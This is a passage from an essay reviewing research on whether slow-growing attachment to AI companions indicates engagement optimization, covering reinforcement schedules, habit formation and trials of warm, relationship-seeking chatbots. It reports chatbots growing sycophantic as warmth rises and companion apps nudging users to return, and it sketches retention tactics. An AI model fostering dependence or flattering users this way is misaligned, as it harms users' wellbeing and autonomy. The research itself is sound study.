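The argument that slow, effortful bonding can be a product of design draws on a different line of research, on how people come to value things because they worked for them. In 1959, Elliot Aronson and Judson Mills recruited college students to join a group that discussed the psychology of sex. Some joined without an initiation, some went through an easy one, and some went through a hard one that required reading sexually explicit material aloud. All of them then took part in a deliberately boring discussion. 1Cademy's *Aronson and Mills' Experiment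 on Justification of Effort* reports that students with the hard initiation liked the group significantly more than the others did.

The usual explanation is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that clash. People are uncomfortable believing both that they went through an ordeal for a group and that the group is dull, and the belief about the group is easier to change.

Later researchers have found the effect again, mostly in small studies. *The effects of severity of initiation on liking for a group* (1966) altered the design to rule out other explanations and still found that suffering increased liking. Kamau, in *What Does Being Initiated Severely Into a Group do?*, repeated the experiment with 70 participants and gave about half of them a separate reward for finishing the initiation. The effect of severity depended on whether participants got that reward. Dissonance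 theory predicts some dependence of this kind, because people who did something for a reward have less need to persuade themselves that they did it out of liking for the group.

The theory behind the effect, cognitive dissonance, has fared worse in replication. Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance* reports a failed replication with nearly 4,900 participants in 39 laboratories. Unlike the initiation experiments, it had people act against their own beliefs and checked whether the beliefs shifted. In *When replication fails*, Sleegers (2024), one of the researchers, argued that the result doesn't refute dissonance theory, because the team tested only one way of producing the effect. That seems fair, and the study didn't directly test the initiation findings. Its failure is still a reason not to rely heavily on a 1959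 result whose replications are far smaller.

People also overvalue what they build. In *The IKEA effect*, Norton, Mochon and Ariely (2012) had participants assemble IKEA boxes, fold origami and build Lego sets. Participants valued their own amateurish work about as highly as experts' work, but the effect faded if they failed to finish or took their work apart. *The IKEA Effect. A Conceptual Replication* (2017) confirmed that people would pay more for products they had assembled, and its results suggest that a feeling of ownership explains the effect.

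Together with thinning, these findings are the best argument for the retention-design view. A designer could reward the user generously on the first evening and less predictably later, and ask the user to do some of the building, such as writing the character's history or working towards the next level. The user would put in months of effort, value the result because of it, and keep going through dull patches. To an observer, this would look like a relationship the user had patiently built for themselves.

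But a task can take effort without taking long. Aronson and Mills's initiation took a single session, and so does folding a paper crane. If the effect depends on ownership, a user might feel that a character is theirs after twenty minutes of choosing its name, face and temperament. The requirement that people finish what they build is also hard to apply to a relationship, which has no last step. Perhaps each completed level or saved memory works as a small finished product, but none of these experiments tested that.

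### From sweets to chatbots

A chatbot answers nearly every message. If the reply itself is the reward, this is continuous reinforcement, and the children on that schedule gave up soonest. The partial reinforcement effect applies only if the reward is something that comes only some of the time, such as an unusually perceptive reply, a surprise or an unlocked feature.

Users who describe themselves as hooked tend to emphasize reliability. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 334 Reddit entries about addictive chatbot use and tied users' dependence to getting exactly what they wanted with minimal effort, which is close to the opposite of a hard initiation. The researchers searched for posts about addiction, so their sample provides little evidence about people who bonded slowly and contentedly. It does show that people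 can become strongly dependent on a chatbot that takes little effort to use.

Reliability also plays a large part in De Freitas's account of attachment to AI companions. The HBS AI Institute's *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions* reports that he cites instant access and steady affirmation as reasons people bond with them. He describes inconsistency, such as abrupt app updates and bad responses to a mental health crisis, as a source of anxious, dysfunctional attachment. Both examples look more like failures than a planned schedule.

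Replies vary in quality without anyone arranging it. A language model normally produces text by drawing each next word at random from a list of likely ones, so the same message can get a flat answer today and a moving one tomorrow. If each reply had an independent one-in-five chance of delighting the user, the user would be on a random-ratio schedule as lean as the children's. Developers would produce this schedule by accident even if they had never heard of reinforcement schedules, or if their chatbot mostly helped people with spreadsheets.

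Uneven replies are very weak evidence of engagement optimization, because other chatbots are often uneven too. If 90% of optimized chatbots and 85% of others are noticeably uneven (invented figures), the likelihood ratio is 1.06, which would raise a 50% suspicion to 51%. People who write about social media face a similar problem. *Prestige, Pride, and Belief* finds no direct evidence that recommendation algorithms implement a variable-ratio schedule, even though the feedback people get from platforms is clearly variable. To show that someone calibrated that variability, a critic would need design records, which aren't public.

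In James and colleagues' experiment, players of the lean machine persisted longest when turns were further apart, and the researchers warned that forcing gamblers to take breaks might backfire. If chatbots work the same way, a user who talks for a few minutes every evening could form a more durable habit of returning than someone who binges. But jobs and bedtimes space out conversations even when no designer intends it. The experiment also used 10-second pauses between bets, so its findings may not apply to chats a day apart.

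### What likes do to posting

Social media offers a test outside the laboratory, on rewards that people give each other. Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021), in *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, analysed more than a million posts by 4,168 people on Instagram and three discussion forums. They borrowed a model of how fast a rat presses a lever. Posting again quickly takes effort, while waiting means missing out on likes. In a simplified version, a person who leaves t days between posts bears a total cost of

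C/t + R × t

where C is how tiresome they find posting and R is their average rate of likes. The cost is lowest when t = √(C/R), so if likes arrive four times as fast, the person should post twice as often.

Real users responded in the predicted direction, but less strongly. On Instagram, people waited about 18% less time between posts, or roughly eight hours less, when their average rate of reward was high. On the forums, they waited 8 to 18% less. The learning model described about 70% of the Instagram users better than a model that left out likes; the rest seemed not to care much about likes. Lindström and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 176 people posted memes for 25 minutes. Each post got 0 to 9 likes in one half of the session and 10 to 19 in the other. People took about 11% longer between posts in the half with fewer likes.

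These results concern the amount of reward people get, not whether it comes intermittently. They suggest that people use something more when it rewards them more, as with the generous slot machine. A company that judged a chatbot by this week's messages would therefore gain more from pleasing people often than from pleasing them intermittently. Rationing rewards would make sense only over a long horizon, as in the toy model of hooks and investments.

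Reward also seems to matter less to the heaviest users. Turner, Gunschera and colleagues (2026), in *A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media*, fitted seven models to the posts of 2,696 Twitter users. The best models combined learning from likes with habit, the tendency to keep posting at one's recent pace regardless of the response. People who posted more often showed more signs of habit. Growing use can therefore begin with reward and continue as reward matters less and less.

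### A schedule with a benign aim

Designers sometimes choose reinforcement schedules to increase use, and say so. *Translating Behavioral Theory into Technological Interventions* (Rabbi, Philyaw-Kotov and colleagues, 2016) describes SARA, a phone app for adolescents and young adults at high risk of substance abuse. The researchers wanted participants to answer a short survey and do two small tasks every evening for 30 days, but people tend to drop out of such studies.

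The team openly borrowed its methods from the psychology of reinforcement. Users filled a virtual aquarium, earning a new fish on almost every day they reported. The team occasionally skipped a day to keep the reward from getting stale. Users also had a 50% chance of seeing a funny or inspiring picture after each completed survey, and a 50% chance of seeing a chart of their own data after the tasks. When a pilot with 13 users went badly, the designers moved more of the reward to the beginning. Users now got a dollar on the first day and up to four fish in the first two days, then a dollar for every three days in a row. The team texted users who stopped reporting.

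In the next trial, 37 users completed 72% of their daily reports in the first ten days, 64% in the next ten and 51% in the last ten, compared with 64%, 49% and 35% in the pilot. Users earned $6.53 on average, while an earlier study with similar participants and completion rates had paid $46.20. The designers changed several things at once and had no control group, so it is unclear how much the schedule contributed.

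By the definition used here, this was engagement optimization, and the designers didn't expect the app to treat anyone. But the aim was to learn how young people come to harm from drugs and alcohol, and few people would call it exploitative. Even proof that a team deliberately chose a variable schedule wouldn't show why it did so, which is a problem for any law that targets variable rewards themselves.

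SARA also shows that a growth curve can reveal little about the effort behind it. Its designers knew the research well and worked through five rounds of design, but the curve still sloped downwards. Some users told them that the fish had become "trivial".

### When the reward stops

The experiment with the coloured balls shows why persistence is more informative than speed. Children on the thinning schedule and children who got a sweet every time both had an easy start, but they behaved very differently once the sweets ran out. Someone who saw only the learning phase could have ranked the groups by speed and still wrongly predicted which group's behaviour would last.

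Two people might grow attached to an AI companion at the same pace for a year, even though one always receives warm replies and the other receives them unpredictably. Suppose an update then makes the replies flat. If the partial reinforcement effect applies here, the first person should notice and drift away within days, while the second should keep trying for longer. The pace at which their attachment grew would not have predicted this difference.

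Long persistence would suggest that the user's rewards had been unreliable, but not that anyone had planned it, since random sampling can also make rewards unreliable. Persistence could have other causes too. Turner and colleagues' frequent posters kept going partly out of habit, people are reluctant to give up what they have built, and some users may hope that an AI they see as an old friend will recover. To distinguish these causes, a researcher would have to withdraw one specific reward from randomly chosen users and compare them with users who kept it.

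## Field studies of how long habits take to form

People sometimes keep doing something that no longer rewards them because they have stopped deciding whether to do it. Psychologists call an action a habit if a situation triggers it automatically because the person has done it in that situation many times. *Context-sensitivity of behavior in field data* (Buyalskaya, Ho and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment with people who habitually ate popcorn at the cinema. While watching a film there, they kept eating even if the popcorn was stale. In a meeting room, or when they had to use their other hand, they ate less if it was stale.

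A habit is different from a bond. People who ate stale popcorn out of habit were not attached to it, and someone may open a companion app every night after brushing their teeth and feel little for the character in it. Habits still bear on the pace of attachment because a bond may depend on hours of use, and a nightly habit adds to those hours. Researchers have also timed habits that no company was trying to create, which we can compare with chatbot use.

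### Sixty-six days

In *How are habits formed* (2009), Lally, van Jaarsveld and colleagues asked 96 volunteers, mostly postgraduate students, to choose a healthy action and link it to the same daily event for 12 weeks, such as eating a piece of fruit with lunch or running for 15 minutes before dinner. Each day, participants reported on a website whether they had done it and rated how automatic it felt, using statements such as "I do without thinking", for a total score between 0 and 42. Everyone who finished got £30, whether or not a habit had formed.

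The researchers then fitted a curve to each person's scores:

automaticity on day x = a − b × e^(−cx)

Here a is the ceiling, b is how far below the ceiling the person started, c sets the speed, and e is about 2.718. With the median values (a = 35, b = 30, c = 0.042), the score starts at 5 and reaches 18 after two weeks, 26 after four, and 33 by day 66. Lally and colleagues counted a habit as fully formed at 95% of its ceiling. The median time to reach that level was 66 days, and individuals ranged from 18 to 254.

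These figures come from fewer than half of the participants. Of the 96 volunteers, 82 supplied enough data, the software could fit the curve to 62, and the fit was good for 39. Some of the others had practised less, and eight showed no increase. But five of the people whose data the software couldn't fit seemed to be improving at a steady rate, and may have been forming the habit slowly. Leaving them out probably makes 66 days look more typical than it is. The longest times are also projections, because the study stopped after 84 days and at least a quarter of the 39 had not yet reached their estimated plateau.

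Missing a single day did almost no harm. Scores fell by an average of 0.29 points afterwards and recovered once the person resumed.

### Why habits grow quickly and then level off

A simple calculation gives a curve of this shape. Suppose each week of use adds one unit to a habit, while a tenth of what had already built up fades. Growth stops at 10 units, because a tenth of 10 is the one unit that each week adds. After n weeks the habit stands at

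10 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)

which is 41% of the ceiling after 5 weeks, 65% after 10 and 88% after 20. The first week adds a whole unit and the twentieth adds 0.14, although the person does exactly the same thing in both weeks.

The habit grew about a fifth as much in weeks 16 to 20 as in the first five weeks, so whether its growth looks fast or slow depends on which weeks someone examines. Likewise, a user whose bond with a chatbot seemed to grow quickly and then level off may be describing the ordinary course of habit formation, and it would be a mistake to infer that the company had changed tactics in between.

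The curve is also hard to recognize in noisy data. Among all 82 participants in the study by Lally and colleagues, the levelling-off curve typically explained 74% of the variation in a person's scores, while a straight line explained 66%. Those participants typically filled in the questionnaire on 47 days. Researchers who asked chatbot users about their feelings four or five times would be very unlikely to tell the two shapes apart.

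### Months for the gym, weeks for handwashing

It is hard to know how typical 66 days is, because few researchers have measured how long habits take to form. In *Time to Form a Habit*, Singh, Murphy and colleagues (2024) found 20 experimental studies of health habits, with 2,601 participants in total. Only four studies reported how long the habits took to form, and 11 of the 20 had a high risk of bias. Individual times ranged from 4 to 335 days. In one study of healthy eating, the median was 59 days, but only 23% of participants reached the researchers' threshold for a habit. Singh and colleagues conclude that health habits usually take two to five months to form, and reject the popular figure of 21 days, which they trace to a self-help book.

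In one of the four studies, French students did the same stretching exercise either in the morning or in the evening. The morning group would have needed an estimated average of 106 days to form the habit, and the evening group 154. Both figures are projections, since the students were in the study for only 90 days.

Buyalskaya and colleagues' *What can machine learning teach us about habit formation* (2023) relied not on questionnaires but on more than 12 million records of gym visits and more than 40 million records of whether hospital staff washed their hands when they had the chance. For each person, the researchers fitted a statistical model to predict the behaviour from circumstances such as the day of the week and the time since the last visit. People become more predictable as a habit takes hold, so the researchers dated each habit to the point where predictability stopped improving.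 That took about six months on average for the gym and a few weeks for handwashing, according to Caltech's *No magic number for time it takes to form habits*.

| Action | Typical time to form a habit | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Washing hands at work | a few weeks | Caltech |
| Drinking, usually water | 59 days (median) | Lally and colleagues |
| Eating something healthy | 65 days (median) | Lally and colleagues |
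| Exercising | 91 days (median) | Lally and colleagues |
| Stretching in the morning | 106 days (mean) | Singh and colleagues |
| Stretching in the evening | 154 days (mean) | Singh and colleagues |
| Going to the gym | about six months (mean) | Caltech |

The comparisons are rough. The three medians come from groups of 10 to 15 people, and the differences between them were not statistically significant. Some hospital workers may have had the habit before they began wearing the badges that recorded their handwashing. Predictability also isn't quite the same as habit, since a person whose job leaves only Tuesday evenings free will go to the gym on Tuesdays whether or not the visits have become automatic.

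Much of the difference in how long gym and handwashing habits take to form may come from counting in weeks rather than repetitions. In the initial data that Buyalskaya and colleagues describe, hospital workers averaged roughly 7,600 chances to wash their hands in about a year, or about 440 in three weeks. Someone who goes to the gym three times a week makes only 78 visits in six months, so the gym habit might take fewer repetitions to form.

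### Habits people would rather not have

The participants in most of these studies were trying to form a good habit, and Singh and colleagues deliberately left out studies of breaking bad ones. Digital products can create both kinds. *Identifying App-Based Meditation Habits and the Associated Mental Health Benefits* found that people who opened a meditation app at similar times on consecutive days were more likely to keep using it and to report that it had improved their mental health. Social media users are often less pleased with their habits.

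Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, tried to measure how much of people's social media use goes beyond what they would choose for themselves. In 2020 they had about 2,000 American adults install an app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. Participants spent 153 minutes a day on these on average. The economists treat addiction as a combination of habit formation and a self-control problem, and they tested for each with a separate intervention. By habit formation they mean only that using something more today makes a person want it more later, with or without a triggering situation. A self-control problem means using more in the moment than one would have chosen in advance.

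To test for habit, the researchers offered a randomly chosen quarter of the participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. This group cut its use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. After the payments stopped, the group's use averaged 19 minutes a day less than the other participants' over the next three weeks, and 12 minutes less over the three weeks after that. Without a habit, the difference should have disappeared as soon as the payments ended.

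To test for self-control problems, the researchers let a random 60% of participants set daily time limits for each app, starting the next day. Participants weren't paid to set limits, and anyone content with their own use would have had no reason to. Yet 78% set limits that restricted their use and still had them in place in the final weeks. Access to the limits cut use by an average of 22 minutes a day, and people were willing to give up an average of $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks.

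Allcott and colleagues then fitted a model to these results. It resembles the stock that builds and fades, except that a larger stock also leads to more use. They estimated that without self-control problems people would spend 48 fewer minutes a day on these apps, or 31% less. They attributed about half of that difference to direct temptation and the rest to habit, which each day's overuse strengthens.

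The 31% estimate depends on the model's assumptions. One is that the limits removed all temptation, which probably makes the estimate too low. The model also predicts that the limits should have worked better over time, as habits weakened, but their effect shrank slightly. The main findings, that use stayed lower after the payments ended and that most people chose to restrict themselves, don't depend on the model. The participants were volunteers, many of them with extra free time early in the pandemic.

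A growth curve would not have shown this. Participants who got neither the bonus nor the limits used the apps for a fairly steady amount of time throughout, so a graph of their use would be nearly flat. If the estimate is right, nearly a third of that time was time they would have chosen in advance not to spend. The researchers found this out by offering people a bonus for staying away and a way to limit their own use.

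The study also gives an indirect estimate of how fast such habits build, although it did not observe any forming. The lasting effect of the bonus fell from 19 minutes to 12 in three weeks, or by about 14% a week. In the study's model, habits build at the same rate as they fade, so a new user of these apps would take about 20 weeks to get 95% of the way to a stable level of use. By this estimate, habits form slowly even with products that many people consider the clearest examples of engagement optimization.

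The experiment doesn't show what the companies intended, because it changed the users' incentives and left the apps as they were. The participants' limits reduced Facebook use the most, followed by the use of web browsers, which mostly show whatever pages a person asks for. In a later policy brief, *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) call it a "key challenge" to separate addictive features, which people would turn off if they could choose in advance, from ones that are simply engaging. They also note that habit formation alone may do no harm, since it can reflect learning or investment that benefits the user.

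### Comparing a chatbot with a glass of water

Habit studies help estimate the denominator of the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of slow growth when nobody is optimizing for engagement. If "slow" means taking longer than 66 days, about half of the people whom Lally and colleagues could time formed habits slowly. Nobody was optimizing those habits, such as drinking water, for engagement. If bonds with chatbots that don't optimize for engagement formed at a similar pace, the denominator would be about 50%. Even if every attached user of every optimizing system bonded slowly, the ratio would be 100 ÷ 50 = 2, which would raise a 50% suspicion to 67%. Taking longer than 66 days to bond would therefore be weak evidence of skilled design.

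The opposite claim could be better supported, because the ratio could fall well below 1 if optimizing systems nearly always worked fast. But the health studies included no such systems, so they can't show whether that happens, and the 20-week estimate for social media doesn't support it. These studies also measured how automatic or predictable an action was, not whether anyone would have missed it. Only trials with chatbots can show whether attachment grows on a similar curve.

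Habit times also vary for reasons unrelated to a designer's aims. If habits depend on repetitions, as friendship seems to depend on hours, then a habit that takes 66 conversations would form in just over nine weeks at one a day, but 33 weeks at two a week. A new job that ends someone's commute could weaken their chatbot habit by removing the situation that prompted it, even if the software stayed the same. Opening an app is a simple action, more like drinking water than going to the gym, and a chatbot answers at once, whereas the benefits of flossing take years to appear. So a chatbot habit might well form in less than 66 days even if nobody had tried to speed it up.

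Companies can influence some of these factors. All five companion apps in the audit by Rauh and colleagues nudged people to return, and a notification at nine every evening provides a regular cue and prompts more repetitions. A deliberate decision to increase use might therefore make a habit form in fewer weeks. But medication reminders and alarms that users set for themselves work the same way.

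## Controlled trials of chatbot use over several weeks

Bonds with chatbots may grow at a different pace from habits such as drinking water or going to the gym, and a few teams have measured them directly in controlled trials. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these trials. The researchers recruited 2,028 UK adults, matched to the population by age, gender and race, to talk to an AI for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. They randomly assigned how warm each person's AI would be. Random assignment rules out an explanation that a survey of existing users could not, which is that warm chatbots might seem to cause attachment only because people who attach easily had picked them.

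### Setting warmth like a dose

The team varied how relationship-seeking the AI was, meaning how much it acted to build a personal bond with the user. A strongly relationship-seeking version joked, expressed emotion, claimed to have had personal experiences, talked about itself and behaved as if it were invested in the user.

Developers can get this behaviour by giving a model written instructions, but users can override them by asking for a different style. When Kirk and colleagues simulated users who did this halfway through a conversation, the scores of instructed models moved by about four points on a ten-point scale. The researchers therefore changed the model's internal workings. A language model such as Llama 3.1, the Meta model they used, turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them in many steps before it produces each word. The researchers gathered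 about 16,000 examples, each pairing a warm reply with a reserved reply to the same message, and used them to train a steering vector, which is a fixed list of numbers. Adding it to the activations partway through these steps made warm replies more likely, and subtracting it made reserved ones more likely. When simulated users asked the steered model to change its style, its score moved by less than a quarter of a point.

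The vector can also be scaled, so adding half of it has roughly half the effect. About 400 people talked to the AI at each of five settings: −1, −0.5, 0 (the ordinary model), +0.5 and +1. In a separate check with 297 people, the AI seemed steadily more relationship-seeking as the setting rose, while its replies stayed about as coherent.

Sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, changed along with warmth. The model's average score on sycophancy tests rose from 37% at −1.5 to 89% at +1.5, a slightly wider range of settings than the trial used. Some of the effects on participants may therefore have come from agreement rather than warmth.

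The researchers also randomly assigned half the participants to discuss personal and emotional matters and the other half to debate UK policy. Independently of the topic, half got an AI with a memory of earlier conversations. In a comparison study, another 1,506 people had a single session with the AI and answered further questions roughly a month later.

### Liking and wanting

Addiction researchers distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to seek it again. The two usually go together, but a gambler may keep returning to a game that no longer gives much pleasure. Kirk and colleagues tested whether people could similarly keep wanting to use a relationship-seeking AI that they no longer enjoyed much.

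The researchers measured liking by asking participants after every conversation how likeable and engaging the AI was. They measured wanting mainly by asking each week whether participants felt sad that the week's conversations were over, a feeling they called separation distress. This is a loose measure, since people can be sad at the end of a holiday without feeling driven to book another.

In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions (the two positive settings) 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones (the two negative settings), on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth session the advantage was 4 points. The gap closed from both sides, because ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points a session while ratings of the cold ones rose by 0.19. ("Engaging" here is an opinion about the AI. Engagement in the sense of measured use hardly varied,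 because the researchers told people when to talk.)

Sadness, by contrast, rose by 1.92 points a week across all the settings, and slightly faster the more relationship-seeking the AI was. On the study's straight-line estimates, the rise works out at about 2.4 points a week for the warm versions and 1.5 for the cold ones.

| Rating, from 0 to 100 | Average advantage of relationship-seeking AI | Change over the month |
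|---|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was | 7.4 points | fell for warm versions, rose for cold ones |
| How helpful it was | no clear difference | no clear difference in trend |
| Sadness that the week's talks were over | 6.0 points | rose 1.9 a week, slightly faster for warm versions |
| Feeling understood and connected | 10.3 points | fell 1.7 a week, slightly faster for warm versions |
| Seeing the AI as a friend, not a tool | 14.5 points | no trend after the first week |

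Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that novelty also wears off in healthy human relationships while attachment deepens. They were worried because participants felt less understood by the chatbot over time, even as they became sadder to part from it.

### What moved the curves

Sadness rose even among people whose AI the researchers had steered away from forming relationships. The researchers hadn't trained any of the five versions on how much people used it, so attachment can evidently grow over weeks without engagement optimization. About 68% of participants had a rising trend in sadness. If that figure held for non-optimizing chatbots in general, then even if optimizing chatbots produced growing attachment in every user, one user's growing attachment would give a likelihood ratio of only 100 ÷ 68, or about 1.5. That would raise a 50% suspicion of optimization to 59%.

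Most of the rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access, so the curve partly reflects the study's schedule. A similar rise could happen outside a trial if a company announced that it would retire a model, or if a free subscription was about to run out.

The topic of conversation also affected how the scores changed over time. People who discussed emotional matters scored 7.2 points higher on reliance than people who discussed politics after one week, and 10.1 points higher after four weeks. For comfort in sharing personal thoughts, the gap grew from 4.2 points to 9.3. Outside a trial, users mostly choose their own topics. Vera probably confided more in Claude as time went on, which could have made her attachment grow even if Claude behaved the same way throughout.

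Participants clearly noticed whether the AI remembered them, but memory had no detectable effect on how much they liked it and few effects on attachment. The AI's lack of memory in Vera's case is therefore weaker evidence than it seemed that nobody was trying to keep her engaged, though the trial lasted only a month.

The effect of the AI's warmth appeared early, mostly as a difference in level. Participants had settled on whether their AI was more like a friend or a tool by the end of the first week, after five conversations. In the straight-line estimates for sadness, the gap between the warm and cold versions was about 4.7 points after the first week and 7.4 after the fourth, so nearly two thirds of the final gap was present at the first weekly survey. This somewhat supports the idea that deliberately induced attachment starts fast. But the gap is between group averages, and people vary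 so much that an outsider could hardly use it to judge one person's history.

Attachment didn't always rise with warmth; it peaked at +0.5 and was lower at +1. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the "uncanny valley", the unease people feel at robots that look almost human. They also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking rose by about 0.95 points a year on a ten-point scale. The median 2025 model was about as relationship-seeking as their own model at +0.28.

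The peak makes companies' motives harder to infer. A company that tried all five settings to find which produced the strongest attachment would choose +0.5, and one that only wanted users to enjoy the conversation would choose a similar setting, because people also found the moderately warm versions the most appealing. Attachment would then grow along the same curve among both companies' users.

### What one user's curve is worth

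Kirk and colleagues also estimated separate trends in liking and wanting for each participant. Both rose for 45% of participants and fell for 18%. Another 14% liked the AI more without wanting it more. The remaining 23% wanted it more while liking it less, which the researchers treat as a sign that dependency may be forming.

This last pattern was more common with relationship-seeking AI. The odds ratio was 1.28, and the researchers calculated that for every 23 people who got a relationship-seeking AI in place of a relationship-avoiding one, one more person would show the pattern. Together, those figures imply that about 25.4% of people with a relationship-seeking AI had it, compared with 21.0% of people with a relationship-avoiding one:

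25.4% − 21.0% = 4.4 percentage points, or about 1 person in 23

(25.4 ÷ 74.6) ÷ (21.0 ÷ 79.0) = 1.28

likelihood ratio = 25.4 ÷ 21.0 = 1.2

An outsider might start out thinking that a user was equally likely to have been given a warm or a cold version of the AI. Learning that the user wanted the AI more while liking it less should raise the outsider's probability of a warm version from 50% to about 55%. If the user didn't show this pattern, the likelihood ratio would be 74.6 ÷ 79.0, or 0.94, and the probability would fall to 49%.

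An outsider would need, on average, the curves of about 540 users of the same chatbot to reach odds of 20 to 1 from evidence this weak. The outsider would also need to know in advance how common the pattern is with each kind of AI.

The figure of 1.2 is uncertain. The difference between the groups is only just significant on an ordinary two-sided test (the researchers used a one-sided test, which gave p = 0.025). Each person's trend in wanting is estimated from at most four weekly ratings, and the statistical method pulls noisy individual trends towards the average. Errors in sorting people into patterns tend to make groups look more alike than they are, so better measurements might give a higher ratio. But hardly anyone outside a trial has better measurements. A user looking back over two years with a chatbot has no daily ratings and usually reports only that the attachment grew slowly,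 which is less informative than knowing how liking and wanting each changed.

Talking about emotional matters instead of politics raised the odds of the pattern (odds ratio 1.27) almost exactly as much as the warm AI did. Kirk and colleagues also compared people who had both a warm AI and emotional topics with people who had neither. The odds ratio was 1.70, which implies rates of about 27% and 18%. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1.5, which would raise a 50% suspicion to 60%. But this figure includes the effect of the topic, which the user may have chosen, so an outsider who used it to judge the AI would be partly blaming the AI for the topic.

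### Warmth as a stand-in for engagement optimization

All these ratios concern whether an AI is relationship-seeking, which is only loosely related to whether anyone optimized it for engagement. Kirk and colleagues point out that developers typically train models on people's preferences in single interactions, when warmth appeals most, so warmth can be a by-product of this training.

In an invented example, 80% of engagement-optimized chatbots and 60% of other chatbots are relationship-seeking. The pattern of rising wanting and falling liking would then appear in 24.5% of users of the engagement-optimized chatbots and 23.6% of users of the others. This lowers the likelihood ratio from 1.2 to 1.04, and a ratio of 1.04 would raise a 50% suspicion of engagement optimization to only 51%.

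The figure of 1.2 could also be too low as a measure of what a growth curve can reveal about a company that optimizes for engagement. Such a company may message users after every absence, discourage them from saying goodnight or unlock new kinds of intimacy as they spend more time. The trial tested none of these tactics, and they might affect attachment in a more recognizable way than warmth does.

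To test whether the pace of growing attachment can show that an AI is optimizing for engagement, researchers could train one model to keep people talking and a similar one without that aim, randomly assign people to them, and track their attachment for weeks or months. No independent team seems to have published such a trial, though companies can compare versions on their own users in A/B tests.

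### ChatGPT for a month

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial that MIT's Media Lab ran with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. The researchers asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversation. They measured emotional dependence, problematic use, loneliness and time with other people.

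Neither the voice nor the topic had a significant effect on any of the four measures, although the conversations differed. People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse on all four, whichever version they had. This is a correlation, and people may have talked more because they were already lonely or dependent.

The lack of effects is hard to interpret. Splitting 981 people into nine groups leaves about 109 in each, so the trial could easily have missed differences as small as those Kirk and colleagues found. Kirk and colleagues also asked about something milder than emotional dependence. They counted wishing to discuss a problem with an AI between sessions as reliance. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper, did link voice to better well-being, but only after adjusting for how long people talked. That adjustment can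 mislead, because a pleasant voice may itself change how long people talk.

The trial may have changed whom people preferred to talk to, which is a separate outcome from dependence. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, analysed a 28-day study with OpenAI that is apparently the same trial, since it also had 981 participants and the same three kinds of conversation. They found that daily conversations shifted people's preferences towards talking to an AI and away from talking to humans, but only when the conversations turned personal. What people talked about also made a difference in the larger trial.

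In two shorter experiments, Shi and colleagues asked people whether they would prefer to tell a human or an AI about a recent emotional experience, then randomly assigned them to one or the other. Five minutes with an AI made people more willing to choose an AI next time, even if they had wanted a human. The researchers had told the AI only to be supportive and empathetic. So part of what looks like growing attachment may be a quick change of opinion that can happen without a company planning it.

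Such a change may not last. In Kirk and colleagues' comparison study, people who had talked once with a warm AI were no more inclined to seek AI companionship a month later than people who had talked once with a cold one. A month of regular conversations with the warm versions did increase that inclination, by 5.8 points. The two teams compared different things, but together their results suggest that a quick change in attitude lasts only with repeated contact.

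### Replika against word games

Kirk's and Fang's teams both used general-purpose models. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, tested a commercial companion app. They randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either chatting with Replika or playing New York Times word games such as Wordle and Connections. They paid participants $110 for completing the study, plus weekly bonuses for taking part on more days, so the amount of use during those three weeks doesn't show how much people liked either activity.

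Four weeks after the payments ended, the researchers asked who had continued. In each group, 65 people replied, and 14 (22%) had continued with Replika and 40 (62%) with the word games. By then, only 6 were still using Replika, compared with 26 still playing the word games.

Despite Replika's relationship levels and early declarations of closeness, most people who tried it for three weeks stopped using it once they were no longer paid. Guingrich and Graziano conclude that the trial doesn't support fears that companion chatbots are more addictive than other online activities. But the comparison wasn't neutral, because the word games used in the trial were also built to bring people back. The researchers chose them partly because, like Replika, they had gamified interfaces, something new every day, rewards for engagement and advertisements for subscriptions.

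People who download Replika because they want a companion may respond very differently from people who are assigned to use it in a study. A companion app could lose nearly all its casual users while the few who stay form strong bonds with it, and later accounts of slow attachment would come only from those few.

Whether the chatbot appeared to increase people's desire for company depended on when the researchers measured it. On days 7 and 14, the Replika group reported a stronger wish for company and support than the word-game group, by about half a point on a five-point scale. By day 21 the difference was no longer significant.

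### Curves inherited from other products

Hwang and colleagues' four-week study of companion users had no randomized comparison, but it shows how attachment to a chatbot can change over time in a way nobody designed. Its generic research chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, with a short instruction to listen to users and keep replies brief. After the first week, people's attachment to it was 0.3 points lower on a seven-point scale than their attachment to their own companion. The gap widened to 0.8 points in the second week, then narrowed to 0.4 in the third and 0.2 in the fourth.

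The chatbot was not designed to withdraw affection and then restore it, although someone who saw only those ratings might suspect that it was. People seem to have started by treating it much like the companion they already had, then noticed the differences, then warmed to it again. Their ratings of their own companions strongly predicted their ratings of the new chatbot. So people may attach quickly to one company's product because of an earlier relationship with another company's. In the fourth week, the 84 people who remained of the original 110 still rated the research chatbot 0.8 points lower than their own companion on questions such as whether it was irreplaceable.

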